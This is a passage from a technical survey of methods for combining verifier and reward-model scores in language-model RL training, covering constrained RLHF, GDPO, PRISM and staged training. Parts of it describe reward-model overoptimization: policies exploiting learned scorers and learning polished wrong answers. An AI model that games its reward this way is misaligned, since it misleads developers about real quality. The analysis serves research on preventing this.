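After two batches below the minimum, both correct answers have positive advantages. The multiplier keeps rising as long as the shortfall lasts. SA-MRPO's weight depends only on the current pass rate, so training can settle at a compromise where the pass rate is below the level the developer wanted.

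Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues introduced this approach for combinations of reward models in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023). They trained GPT-2 to continue conversations, using one score for word overlap with a reference reply and another for whether the reply had the right intent, such as asking a question. As either score rose, an average of other text-quality measures first improved and then declined. They called the turning point a proxy point and used it as the threshold for that score.

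Their most successful version keeps the policy as close as possible to the original model while holding each score at its proxy point. A multiplier can become negative, so a score above its target counts against the response. This version outperformed PPO with fixed weights when both methods had the same number of preliminary runs, and it was more stable when training ran three times as long. Thresholds 10% higher or lower gave worse results. A developer could set both a minimum pass rate and a cap on the reward-model score, but finding the cap requires some trusted measure of quality.

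The multiplier and the policy can also oscillate as each adjusts to the other. Moskovitz and colleagues note that standard theory guarantees convergence only for the averages of the two over training, not for the final policy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses the missing guarantee, again for one primary reward with minimum levels on the others.

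Girgis and colleagues prove that if GRPO adds the scores before standardizing them, changing one multiplier also changes the relative influence of the other scores, through the shared standard deviation. They therefore standardize each score first. They make the multipliers and the main reward's weight sum to 1, which helps in groups where every answer is wrong. If the verifier's multiplier rises to 0.9, the preference weight falls to 0.1, and C's advantage in such a group drops from +1.34 to +0.13. If the raw scores were added before standardizing, it would stay at +1.34 for any multiplier. Girgis and colleagues report better adherence to the constraints in a grid world, a driving benchmark and a mathematical reasoning task, with equal or better task performance.

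A constraint applies to the average pass rate, so a policy can satisfy it while still failing some problems every time. Consider a policy that always solves 80 of 100 problems and never solves the other 20. It meets an 80% minimum, and if the pass rate rises slightly above that, the multiplier can decline to zero. The preference score then trains the policy to write polished wrong answers to the problems it can't solve. If the policy can't reach 80%, the multiplier instead grows until the preference score has little effect. A gate applies to each response, so it would give those wrong answers no preference reward. But it has no target pass rate, so it follows the same rule whether the pass rate is 90% or 60%. A developer could gate the preference reward and also constrain the pass rate.

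### One policy for each reward

All these methods still add the rewards into one advantage per response. In *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes the rewards compete within each update, even if the algorithm standardizes them separately as GDPO does. For example, if two rewards' gradients have equal length and a cosine of −0.5, a step along their sum improves each reward half as fast as a step of the same length along that reward's own gradient.

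Their method, PRISM, trains one positive policy per reward and one negative policy for all of them. Let $\pi_0$ be the policy at the start of an update. Each positive policy $\pi_k^+$ shifts $\pi_0$ toward responses that score well on reward $k$, and the negative policy $\pi^-$ shifts it toward responses that do badly on any reward. The combined policy is

$$\pi^\star \propto \frac{\prod_k (\pi_k^+)^{\alpha_k}}{(\pi^-)^{\nu}}, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k - \nu = 1.$$

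This formula gives the policy that exactly maximizes the weighted rewards minus penalties for failing on any of them and for distance from $\pi_0$. In practice, PRISM applies it to each token by adding the policies' logits, the unnormalized log-probabilities, with weights $\alpha_k$ and $-\nu$. Suppose the correctness policy favors one token over another by 2 in log-odds, the preference policy disfavors it by 1 and the negative policy disfavors it by 2. With weights of $0.55$, $0.50$ and $-0.05$, the combined log-odds are $1.1 - 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.7$, so PRISM picks that token over the other 67% of the time.

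Training a full model for each policy would take a lot of compute, so Liang and colleagues use a single model with a different learned prefix for each policy. The positive policies all update the shared model, while the negative policy updates only its own prefix. Gradients from different rewards can therefore still conflict in the shared parameters. The evidence that PRISM reduces this conflict comes from final scores and ablations. On a tool-use benchmark, replacing the separate positive policies with a shared one lowered strict accuracy from 36.2% to 34.4%, and removing the negative policy lowered it to 34.8%.

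PRISM also does not prioritize correctness. To train the negative policy, it applies a sigmoid to each standardized score and takes the geometric mean, treating low values as failures. In the running example, A, B, C and D get 0.39, 0.53, 0.46 and 0.41. A is correct, but its low reward-model score gives it the lowest value, so it is treated as the worst failure.

The next table compares PRISM with GDPO in tests that use one reward for correctness and one for format. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

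| Model and test | Correct: GDPO, PRISM | Right format: GDPO, PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, GPQA | 28.3%, 33.0% | 26.3%, 81.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GPQA | 29.0%, 29.2% | 76.6%, 88.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GPQA | 29.9%, 31.9% | 85.9%, 88.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, tool use | 36.4%, 36.2% | 93.8%, 95.2% |

Most of the improvement is in format. The GPQA percentages are consistent with a test of 448 questions, so each accuracy figure has a standard error of about two points, and only the gain for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B is clearly large relative to that error. The paper's combined score for Qwen2.5-1.5B puts PRISM 8.0 points ahead of GDPO because of an averaging error, and the lead calculated from the separate columns is 2.6 points.

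Another experiment used learned scores for helpfulness and safety. PRISM scored higher than the best alternative on both measures across all three sets of prompts. On Alpaca, for example, its helpfulness score was 3.17, compared with 3.03. The evaluation appears to use the same scorers as the training, so the higher scores may reflect better exploitation of the scorers rather than better responses. No experiment combined a verifier with a preference reward model.

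PRISM's main practical advantage is that a developer can change the balance between rewards without retraining. On tool-use prompts, increasing the weight of the correctness, format or length policy improved the corresponding measure. PRISM requires more computation, because each token needs one calculation per reward and one for the negative policy, or four calculations with three rewards. Running them in parallel on eight H800 processors increased the time per response only from 2.01 to 2.12 seconds, but a busy server would have less spare capacity for this.

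### One reward after another

Sequential training uses one scorer at a time, so it needs no weights to combine scores. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) starts with human preferences, then trains on instruction following, mathematics, code and software engineering. It argues that this sequence resists catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills during later training, and reports results after each stage.

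The order of the training stages isn't settled. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) appears to move the preference stage later, after reinforcement learning on several domains at once and a distillation stage. In distillation, the model learns from teacher models' predictions on its own responses.

Training in stages means choosing how long each stage lasts instead of choosing weights. If a developer took one small step with the verifier and an equal step with the reward model, the result would be close to per-source normalization with equal weights. During a long preference stage, the verifier's score no longer counts against a polished wrong answer such as C. The decline in coding performance during DeepSeek's run with the helpfulness reward is an example of the possible damage. If the verifier stage comes last, the final updates reward correctness, but nothing in the reward preserves the writing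 style that the policy learned earlier.
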